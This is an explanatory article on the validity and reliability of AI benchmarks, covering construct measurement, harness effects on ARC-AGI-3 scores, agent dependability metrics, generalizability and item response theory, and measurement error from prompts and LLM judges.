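# Validity and reliability of AI measurement instruments, and how to produce evidence of validity at scale

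## What counts as a measurement instrument for AI

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, that people use to compare AI systems. Developers, buyers and regulators treat benchmark scores as evidence about things they cannot see directly, such as whether a model can reason about mathematics or would be safe to put in charge of refunds. Researchers in educational and psychological testing have long judged test scores by their reliability and validity. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the systems rather than error. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from the scores. Both depend on the measurement instrument, which is the whole procedure that produces a score. For an AI system, that procedure includes much more than a list of questions.

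Scores now have legal and commercial consequences. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act names benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and a high-risk classification brings considerably heavier obligations (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., *Measurement to Meaning*, 2025). Organisations test rival products before buying one. Developers use scores to decide what to release and where to focus further training, and if the instrument misses the capability they care about, that training improves the score rather than the capability. Checks on these instruments lag behind their use. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments by March 2026 on draft guidance for automated benchmarks, it conceded in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices to support valid evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

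### From a concept to a score

A model's mathematical reasoning ability is a *construct*, a property that nobody can observe directly and that a score can at best reflect. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers should measure constructs the way social scientists measure ideology or democracy. They adapt a four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier (2001). The *background concept* is everything that people mean by a term. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, which connects the term to things an observer can record. The *instrument* is the set of procedures and materials that produce numbers, and the *measurements* are those numbers.

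At the first level, the team finds that education researchers have several rival accounts of mathematical reasoning, and that philosophers and psychologists dispute what reasoning itself is. Benchmarks also start from different concepts. MATH, a 2021 collection of competition problems, starts from problem-solving ability, while FrontierMath starts from AI's potential contributions to mathematical research. A model's score could therefore improve on one and not on the other without contradiction.

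Systematization narrows the concept. Our team might define it as the ability to reach the correct final answer to a competition problem that the model has not seen before. The team must also name its *indicators*, the variables it will record, and say how to combine them. Here, it would record whether each final answer is correct and average the results over problems. ReasonEval, another mathematics benchmark, instead evaluates whether individual reasoning steps are correct and whether they are redundant. A final-answer definition leaves out proof writing, which many mathematicians would consider central. A test that fails to cover important parts of its construct has *construct underrepresentation*.

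The more common failure, according to Wallach and colleagues, is to go from a loose idea to an instrument without defining the concept in writing. The choice of problem sources then becomes the definition. This makes the definition harder to challenge, because a mathematics teacher can dispute a written definition more easily than a scoring script.

Operationalization turns the definition into an instrument. The team collects *items*, each a single question or task, and writes the prompt that goes with them. It picks a *harness*, the software that presents items to the model, gives it tools and memory, and collects its answers. Then it writes a scoring rule and a method for aggregating the scores. All of this is the instrument, and the errors made at this stage are mundane. A script that marks "0.5" wrong where the answer key has "1/2" penalises models for notation. This produces *construct-irrelevant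 variance*, differences in score that come from something other than the construct. A bug might also silently drop the geometry problems from the average.

Application means running the instrument, which raises the question of what population its items sample. If the team takes its problems from American high-school contests, the result applies to those contests but does not necessarily apply to, say, the questions students ask a tutoring product. Those questions are also hard to sample. A student's next message depends on the system's last answer, so replaying old conversations with a different system does not reproduce how students would use the new one. Evaluators can simulate the students, but Wallach and colleagues warn that the simulation then needs its own careful validation.

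The last process in the framework is interrogation, in which people check the instrument and its measurements against evidence. In mathematics, for example, Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that models' performance on numerical reasoning tasks correlated with how often the specific numbers appeared in the training data, although skill at reasoning should not depend on that frequency.

### From a score to a claim

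The framework covers only measurements, but people usually go on to make claims based on them. A *claim* is any assertion, judgement or decision about the system. In an example from Salaudeen and colleagues, a system correctly answers 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, so the measurement is 75%. That score could support a modest claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. This claim is about a *criterion*, an observable outcome that people want a score to predict. The score could also be used as evidence for a far more ambitious claim about a construct, that the system has reached human-expert-level mathematical reasoning. The further a claim goes beyond what the team measured, the more evidence the team needs.

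Salaudeen and colleagues consider the modest claim reasonable because they say Olympiad problems often involve linear algebra. That premise is doubtful, because the Olympiad sticks to school-level algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, and its solutions seldom need linear algebra. So even this short inference could fail. But a claim about a criterion can be checked directly, in this case by testing the system on the textbook, while no such check exists for human-level reasoning.

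Wallach and colleagues start with a concept and ask how to build an instrument for it, while Salaudeen and colleagues start with an existing benchmark and ask which claims it can support. Salaudeen's group reasons that nobody can build a tailored evaluation for every claim, and that a score too weak to support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. A reader who has only a published score can use only the second approach, and still needs to know exactly what produced the score.

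### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. In September 2026 the foundation published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same semi-private set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%. The results differed because the foundation used two different harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning state between requests and compacts long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. The foundation ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

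| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings, maximum for 62.7% and high for 99.9%. With high effort on both harnesses, the gap is 45 points. With reasoning switched off, Astra on the adapter still scores 34 points above its best Standard result. The 99.9% run on the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run.

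The two harnesses measure different things, so neither score is the real one. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under one minimal interface, which is what someone ranking models needs. The adapter shows how well a model does with the context-management features its own maker designed for it, which is more informative for someone about to deploy Astra with those features switched on. The common interface is not neutral in every sense, because a model trained to rely on preserved reasoning state may lose more under it than other models do. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels the conditions.

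A score can mislead when it is reported without the harness used to produce it. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology site TNW reports that the press widely compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, so the gap is smaller but still very large. The headline of TNW's correction arguably overstates the harness's role, because a harness can't produce a score without a model, and the score reflects both.

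The scoring rule also matters. ARC-AGI-3 takes account of how many actions a player needs, and the human baseline for each level is the median count among the people who completed it. On the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than that baseline on 96% of levels. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, whom OpenAI quotes on its launch page, described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". His claim covers only the benchmark. The foundation declines to call Astra a general intelligence, and points out that its games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics that do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

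This lesson applies beyond one benchmark. Evaluators often call the harness a scaffold. Agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools, and NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, lists scaffolding design among the additional considerations in evaluating them.

### Validity and system validation

Engineers use "validation" to mean confirming with objective evidence that a product meets the requirements of a specific intended use. This definition comes from ISO 9000, the quality-management vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that procures an AI system and validates that it meets the organisation's business needs. "System validation" is a clearer name for this activity because it assesses the system, whereas validity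 is a property of an interpretation or use of scores.

System validation and valid interpretation of a test score can each occur without the other. A school considering an AI mathematics tutor might test it on a well-made set of fraction problems and find that it gets most of them wrong. The school's interpretation of the score is valid, but the tutor fails system validation. Another tutor might score 95% because the test problems were in its training data. If the school approves that tutor, the paperwork for system validation is complete, but it relies on an invalid interpretation of the score. NIST's outline also separates the two concepts, treating "validation" as a type of evaluation and "validity" as a property of the approach to testing.

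### Reliable measurements and dependable systems

"Reliability" also has two meanings. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary guidance, treats "valid and reliable" as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and both adjectives describe the system. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) borrows an international definition of reliability as the ability of an "item" to perform as required, without failure, over a given time and under given conditions. "Item" here means a product, not a test question. A plainer word for this property is dependability.

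In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also aim to measure dependability. They divide it into four dimensions: consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, defined narrowly as limits on how much harm a failure does. One of their twelve metrics, outcome consistency, shows why accuracy cannot substitute for dependability. They run each task several times and compute the agent's success rate $p$ on it. The task's consistency is $1-4p(1-p)$, where $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome and the factor of 4 scales its maximum, one quarter, to 1. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks.

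A task contributes 1 to outcome consistency if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent solves the same 70 of 100 tasks on every run, and another has a 70% chance of success on each task. Both have an accuracy of 70%, but with enough runs the first scores 1 on outcome consistency and the second scores 0.16. The difference matters to deployers because, as the same research group told NIST in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), targeted mitigation is possible when the set of failures is fixed and identifiable, but not when failures change from run to run.

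An instrument can measure the erratic agent precisely. Running the agent 100 times on each of the 100 tasks gives 10,000 independent attempts, enough to estimate its success rate with a standard error of about half a percentage point. If three more agents that succeed at random 50%, 60% and 80% of the time are tested the same way, more than 99% of the variation in the four scores reflects real differences between the agents. The scores are highly reliable, but a customer who gives any of these agents a single task still can't tell in advance whether it will succeed.

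AI agents behave erratically in practice. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They set the temperature, the usual control on randomness in a model's output, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Overall dependability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks, each run with one harness, provide limited evidence about the industry as a whole.

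Dependability is itself a construct, and the instruments that measure it can also fail. Cuadron and colleagues had earlier found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. If an agent confidently and correctly solves a task with a faulty answer key, it is marked wrong and looks overconfident. Rabanser and colleagues found that measured predictability was better for almost every agent on the 26 clean tasks than on the full set. Using too few runs can also distort the results. With five runs per task, the formula above gives the erratic agent an expected consistency of about 0.33, roughly double the 0.16 it would approach with unlimited runs, because so few attempts often produce a lopsided mix of successes and failures by chance.

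## Reliability and the sources of error in a score

When one model scores three points above another, an evaluator needs to know whether a second measurement would show the same gap. *Reliability in Educational Measurement* (Lee and Harris, 2025) describes three main theories for answering this question: classical test theory, generalizability theory and item response theory. Psychometricians developed all three for people who sit exams. In AI evaluation, the model is the examinee and the benchmark's items are the exam questions.

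### True scores and error

Classical test theory treats an observed score $X$ as a true score $T$ plus random error $E$. A model's true score is the average it would get over endless repetitions of the measurement. Reliability is the variance of true scores across models divided by the variance of observed scores. A true score is repeatable but not necessarily accurate. If a scoring script penalises a model's notation on every run, the penalty is part of that model's true score, and reliability figures will not reveal it.

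A single error term also does not show where the error comes from. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, replaces it with several terms, one for each feature of the procedure that could have been different. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), describes a writing test in which 100 people respond to four prompts and two raters mark every response. The marks vary because of the people, prompts, raters and every combination of these, which makes seven components of variance.

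A benchmark with one set of items and an automatic answer key has fewer components. The score of model $m$ on item $i$ is

$$X_{mi} = \mu + \nu_m + \nu_i + \nu_{mi} + \varepsilon_{mi}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\nu_m$ is how far the model stands above or below it, and $\nu_i$ is how easy the item is. The model-by-item term $\nu_{mi}$ covers cases where a model does better or worse on an item than its general standing would predict. The residual $\varepsilon_{mi}$ is whatever changes from run to run. With only one run per item, nobody can separate the last two terms, so evaluators pool them into one error variance, $\sigma_e^2$.

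If every model answers the same items, a hard item lowers all the scores equally and doesn't affect the comparison, so item variance drops out. The remaining error averages out over the $n$ items. The *generalizability coefficient* is the reliability that results:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \sigma_e^2/n}$$

### Reliability falls as models converge

Suppose a benchmark has 200 items and the error variance is 0.10 per item, so the error variance of an average score is 0.0005. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, their variance is 0.0025 and the coefficient is 0.0025/0.0030, or 0.83. If the true accuracies of a later group of models have a standard deviation of only 1 point, their variance is 0.0001 and the coefficient falls to 0.17. The benchmark would then need 4,000 items to bring the coefficient back to 0.8.

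The items and the size of the error are the same for both groups. Each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so two models have to differ by about 6 points before an evaluator can tell them apart with 95% confidence. Gaps of that size are common in the first group and almost absent in the second. Reliability therefore depends on both the instrument and the systems it is applied to, and a published coefficient means little unless the publisher specifies those systems. A benchmark can also become unreliable without any change to its items, because models' scores move closer together as developers catch up with one another.

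*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found this effect in real scores from LLM judges, which are language models that score other models' answers. The study measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between the systems being scored. When Anand narrowed the comparison to ten current frontier models, that share fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four sets of items.

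### Accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy beyond it

Item difficulty matters when the goal is to measure how accurate a model is, rather than which of two models is better, because a different sample of questions might have been easier. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider population of similar questions that the set could have come from.

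The two agents from the discussion of dependability show why benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have different uncertainty. The first agent solves the same 70 of 100 tasks every time, so a single run is enough to find its benchmark accuracy of exactly 70%. Its generalized accuracy has a standard error of about 4.6 points, which only new tasks can reduce, because rerunning the same tasks gives the same results. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of solving each task, so one run leaves a standard error of about 4.6 points in both quantities, and repeated runs shrink both.

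Evaluators usually calculate a score's standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the publication, this gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a fixed set of questions, because it counts differences between those questions as uncertainty. The same formula is valid for generalized accuracy, which extends to similar questions, and running each question several times makes the estimate more precise. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, a developer can truthfully say that its model beat a rival on the benchmark, but has no good evidence that the model would do better on similar questions.

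Keller and colleagues also tried a third method, a generalized linear mixed model. For answers that are right or wrong, the simplest version is logistic:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}} = \theta_m - b_i$$

Here $p_{mi}$ is the chance that AI model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly, $\theta_m$ is the AI model's ability and $b_i$ is the item's difficulty. The statistical model is "mixed" because it estimates a separate ability for each AI model but treats the item difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. Treating the difficulties as random lets the analyst draw some inferences about items outside the benchmark.

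The evaluation covered 22 frontier language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge). The mixed model gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from the simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. This gain in precision requires more assumptions and holds only if they suit the data, which the method provides some ways to check.

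The difficulty estimates for GPQA-Diamond show that chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models, and the typical question was about equally hard whether its writer had labelled it undergraduate, graduate or expert level. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Either way, evaluators can't rely on the writers' labels to select a subset that is hard for models.

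The mixed model also splits the variance into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, word problems about a table of penguins and questions about the validity of logical arguments. The models answered each penguin question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one penguin question to another. An evaluator with money for more testing would therefore gain relatively more from new questions on the penguin task and from repeated runs on the logic task.

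*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a related approach. It points out that evaluation data are nested, with repeated answers belonging to items, items to subdomains and subdomains to domains. Its models estimate all the levels together, so a low score on one reasoning benchmark also informs the estimate for another. This helps most when there is little data, such as fewer than 20 results per evaluation, as can happen when a single agentic task costs hundreds of dollars to run. But sharing information between benchmarks only helps if they are related, and the analyst has to decide whether they are before fitting the model.

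### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The mixed model above treats all items as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. Item response theory can drop that assumption by giving each item a discrimination $a_i$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The item's discrimination, $a_i$, determines how fast that chance changes as ability rises. If $a_i$ is 1, a model one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a model one unit below succeeds 27% of the time. If $a_i$ is 3, they succeed 95% and 5% of the time, so a single answer provides much more information about which model is stronger.

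This also explains why a benchmark can be reliable for some models and unreliable for others. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, a Stanford textbook, define the information in a test at ability $\theta$ as the sum of $P(1-P)$ over its items, for the simple case where all discriminations are 1. Reliability at that ability is then

$$\rho(\theta) = 1-\frac{1}{I(\theta)\,\sigma_\theta^2}$$

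where $I(\theta)$ is the information and $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of ability in the population. An item that a model has a 50% chance of solving contributes 0.25, while an item it solves 98% of the time contributes only about 0.02. With 200 such items and an ability variance of 1, reliability is 0.98 for the first model and about 0.74 for the second. Adding more easy items would hardly help with the strongest models, because they nearly always get them right. The same calculation makes short adaptive tests possible, since an evaluator can choose the items that are most informative about a given model.

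The book's *Conclusion* reports that these models fit AI benchmark data well even though psychometricians designed them for people. That does not mean that AI systems think like people, because the formula only requires answers to items of varying difficulty. The formula does assume that one ability underlies all the answers, but an AI system may be excellent at coding and poor at medical reasoning. A single $\theta$ hides that difference when a benchmark mixes the two.

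### Error from prompts, runs and harnesses

The formulas so far assume that the prompt and the harness stay fixed. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) varied both to measure how much error they add. The method applies generalizability theory to the whole procedure. The analyst runs a pilot study that varies every feature of interest in combination, uses a mixed model to estimate the variance from each, and then projects the error of other designs, such as one with fewer items and more prompts. The paper analyses one of the AI benchmarks published by MLCommons, a non-profit that paid Messing's salary for the work.

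The first test used 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with four prompt wordings, three models, three temperature settings and eight runs of each combination. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the average score. The terms involving prompt wording together accounted for only 2.7%, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings. Repeated runs added hardly any information. A plan that ran each question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as one that used the same budget for new questions first, and then for new prompt wordings.

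How much error prompts cause depends on which prompts an evaluator accepts as versions of the same test. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance from prompts to 70%. Messing also cites Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found that formatting alone could change accuracy by as much as 76 points. Messing requires the task, content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring to stay the same across prompts. This rule is sensible, but it also excludes mistakes that careless evaluators make.

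Scores can still vary between runs when the temperature is set to zero. Messing cites Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found standard deviations in accuracy of up to nine points at temperature zero because of variation in the computing infrastructure. Even without that variation, zero temperature would only hide the model's uncertainty, because a model that gives one answer a probability of 51% and another 49% would produce the first every time.

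Anand had a different problem with repeated runs. The service that passed requests to the models stored earlier responses and at first returned exact copies for 99.8% of the repeats, so the measured run-to-run error was zero. Anand noticed only because the study had logged an identifier for each response, which many evaluators don't record.

The harness adds error when it helps some models more than others, as it may have done with ARC-AGI-3. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks. The leaderboard's intervals account only for variation between repeated attempts at the same tasks, and they did not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of adjacent models. When Messing added the uncertainty from the choice of tasks and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs. The effect of a particular harness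 on a particular model had a standard deviation of 3.5 points.

Messing describes intervals based only on repeated runs as lower bounds on the uncertainty. This is right for claims about command-line work in general, but under NIST's distinction, such intervals can be correct for benchmark accuracy, which concerns only these 89 tasks. Similarly, a company that will deploy an agent in one harness has no reason to include the variation across the other five. The leaderboard's intervals mislead because readers use them for broader claims than they can support. OpenAI notes in its system cards that resampling only the attempts at each problem can make intervals too narrow.

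Random error also turns into bias when a developer can choose which score to publish. Singh and colleagues (2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 before launch on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and published only the top scorer's result. Even if all 27 variants were equally good, the best score would be about two standard deviations of the error above the average. Using 4,676 Arena votes, Messing estimated that this kind of selection would add 45 points to a model's Elo rating, which the site uses to rank models. The estimate rose to 56 points when one LLM judge with one prompt replaced the voters, and fell to 32 when the scores were averaged over three judges and five prompts.

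### Error from LLM judges

LLM judges matter most where there is no answer key. Messing's second test used AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons in which judges decide whether a response crosses a safety line. Four models answered 36 prompts each, leaving 141 responses after three refusals were excluded. Three LLM judges rated every response, using five wordings of the judging prompt and eight repeats. The judges found 94% of the responses safe, so most of the disagreement concerned a few borderline cases.

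Overall differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score. Disagreements about particular responses added 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the prompt wording added 12.4%. These three sources total 73%, and the figure stayed between 68% and 83% when any one judge was dropped, so a single unusual judge can't explain the result. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. The full design cost 120 times as much as the single-judge version and cut the error by only another 5%.

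More data does not fix the error that comes from using a single judge and prompt. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, Messing computed ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt, where the target value was the average over the whole set of judges and prompts. The intervals contained the target about as often as they should with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000, because they kept narrowing around the average for that one judge and prompt.

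If one judge is stricter than another with every model by the same amount, the choice of judge changes the reported safety rate but not the ranking. A ranking only suffers when judges favour different models. Messing's analysis does not capture that interaction, but Anand's does, because it treats the systems as the thing to measure. With $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs, the error variance is

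$$\sigma_\delta^2 = \frac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{n_i}+\frac{\sigma_{mj}^2}{n_j}+\frac{\sigma_{mij}^2}{n_i n_j}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_j n_r}$$

and reliability is $\sigma_m^2/(\sigma_m^2+\sigma_\delta^2)$. The second term, $\sigma_{mj}^2/n_j$, is the disagreement between judges about which systems are better. It doesn't contain the number of items, so with a single judge, reliability can never rise above $\sigma_m^2/(\sigma_m^2+\sigma_{mj}^2)$, however many items the evaluator adds. If no judge varies, the formula reduces to the simpler coefficient given earlier.

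Anand estimated these ceilings from 350,000 judgements. The study scored 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each, on items from three public benchmarks. A slightly different group of systems answered a fourth set of items, which Anand selected because systems' scores on them differed widely. Nine judges each rated every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. Six judges were current models, and the other three included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one. The table gives the ceiling for a single judge and the number of judges needed to reach a reliability of 0.8 with 30 items and three runs.

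| Items | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, all nine judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 | 0.600 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 | 0.706 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 | 0.792 | 2 |
| Selected items | 0.929 | 1 | 0.746 | 2 |

The algebra implies a ceiling, but its height depends on which judges an evaluator is willing to use. With current judges, three of the four sets clear the conventional threshold of 0.8. MT-Bench needs 25 judges partly because the number of items is limited to 30. With a ceiling of 0.600, the formula shows that three judges would be enough if items were unlimited, so an evaluator in that position should add both judges and items.

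Changing the question helped more than adding judges. On matched material, Anand replaced the generic 0-to-5 rubric with MT-Bench's own template, which has a 10-point scale and includes reference answers for some categories. This raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 and reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better raised the ceiling to 0.986. This result comes from only 11 systems, but the lower end of its 95% interval, 0.934, is still above every ceiling for the generic rubric with the full panel. Anand is the sole author of the preprint and shares the data only on request, so other researchers have not yet confirmed the numbers.

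Many published improvements are too small for these instruments to detect. Anand collected 17 claimed improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to a 5-point scale. With one judge and the benchmark's full 80 questions, two systems had to differ by at least 0.54 points for the difference to be distinguishable from error, and none of the 17 improvements was that large. Some of them may still be real, but MT-Bench scores alone can't establish that.

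### When a reliability coefficient misleads

A common shortcut is to compute a reliability coefficient from one judge's scores and treat it as a property of the judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows why this fails. One of the coefficients is KR-20, which measures how consistently a set of $K$ yes-or-no items ranks whatever the test is measuring:

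$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

Here $p_j$ is the share of "yes" verdicts on item $j$ and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. The formula has no term for the judge. With one judge and one prompt, the scores mix the judge's mistakes with real differences between the answers, and no calculation on those scores can separate the two.

Zhu tested this on 210 short answers to science questions, each paired with a checklist of ten claims. Zhu built the answers from known claims, so the correct verdicts were established in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as judge and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers, with 4.72% of those verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A KR-20 of 0.52 is therefore not evidence of a mediocre judge here, since a judge that made no mistakes would have scored almost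 the same.

The close match is partly luck. Zhu's judge tended to make several mistakes on the same answer, which raised the coefficient. With independent mistakes, the coefficient would have averaged 0.470. The simulations are more convincing. When Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 went from 0.01 to 0.68. The example of converging models shows the same effect, with models in place of answers.

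A second coefficient came out between 0.52 and 0.74 at pass marks where the judge's pass-or-fail decisions were right 90% to 96% of the time, so it is not the probability that a decision is correct, though it is easy to mistake for it. Even with a perfect judge, the coefficient would have been only 0.54 to 0.68. The third coefficient, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, estimates whether an answer would still pass with a different sample of checklist claims, not whether the judge marked these claims correctly.

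*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds typos, line breaks and synonyms to the judging prompt, then fits a version of the item response model for graded scores to separate the effect of the prompt from the quality of the answer. It treats a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable, and a low value as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu objects that reliability also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. This is a sound objection to any fixed cutoff. It matters less when comparing judges that scored the same answers, although a judge with clustered mistakes can still look better than it is.

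To learn about the judge itself, an evaluator needs correct labels or must vary the judge or its prompt. Using labels, Zhu found that the judge accepted 10.4% of the claims missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those present. The judge was too lenient, and a few checklist lines caused many of its mistakes, so the evaluator would know which lines to rewrite. These rates come from one judge, one run and artificial answers, and counting the 30 unusable outputs as errors would raise the overall error rate to 18.3%. The argument about what KR-20 can and cannot separate does not depend on any of these numbers.

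### Consistent but wrong

Suppose an LLM judge always prefers the first of two answers, and an evaluator compares every pair of models, always putting the model whose name comes first alphabetically in the first position. Each model then beats every model after it in the alphabet. Scores differ between models, but each model's score is the same for every item and every run, so the generalizability coefficient is 1. The scores are perfectly reliable even though they depend only on the models' names.

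Real judges show a weaker form of this bias. In Anand's study, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. That gap is larger than the median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates, which was 7.0 points. Running each comparison in both orders and taking the mean removes the advantage on average, but only about one in six of the papers Anand audited reported controlling for order.

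Changing the order doesn't remove other biases. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, some studies suggest that judges give higher scores to longer answers and to models from their own family. Judges from one developer may share these preferences, and adding more of them would then make the score more stable but not more accurate. Gaps in the items have a similar effect. In Messing's example, a toxicity benchmark that leaves out coded hate speech would give precise estimates of an incomplete concept.

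Low reliability does limit what an evaluator can learn about validity, though. One way to check a benchmark is to see whether its scores correlate with a criterion, such as how often a project's maintainers accept a model's patches. Error in either measure weakens the correlation. The *attenuation formula*, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, gives the size of the effect:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

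where $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. Take the benchmark from the illustrative example, with its reliability of 0.17 among closely matched models, and suppose that the acceptance rate has a reliability of 0.6. If the true correlation is 0.8, the evaluator should expect to observe only about 0.25, and might wrongly discard a useful benchmark. With the more varied models, for which the benchmark's reliability is 0.83, the same true correlation would appear as about 0.57.

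The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the same LLM judge scores both the benchmark and the outcome, its biases will affect both scores in the same direction. The observed correlation can then be higher than the true one, which makes the benchmark look like a better predictor of the outcome than it is.

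## Validity as support for a claim

Law graduates in the United States normally have to pass a bar examination before they can practise. If a language model passes one, its developer might claim that the model answers bar questions, that it would pass next year's paper, that it reasons about law, or that it can do a lawyer's work. The same score would be the evidence for all four claims, and a reliability coefficient can't show which are justified, since even a biased judge can produce perfectly reliable scores. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what other evidence such claims need, and about whether validity belongs to a test or to the conclusions people draw from it.

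### Constructs and the laws around them

Psychologists used to judge a test mainly by its correlation with a criterion. The first Binet intelligence scale, for example, gained acceptance because its scores tended to agree with teachers' opinions of their pupils. This approach suits an employer who only wants to predict job performance, but not a psychologist measuring a trait such as anxiety, for which every available criterion may be as doubtful as the test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained how to validate tests in such cases. They defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people" that shows in their test performance.

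A construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, the system of laws that connect constructs to each other and to things people can observe. A researcher derives predictions from the network and checks them against data. In a hypothetical example, scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to predict sweating from the scores, but if the researcher claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition. Further studies find that X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The researcher would expect this pattern if X measured proneness to anxiety, but not if it measured ambition.

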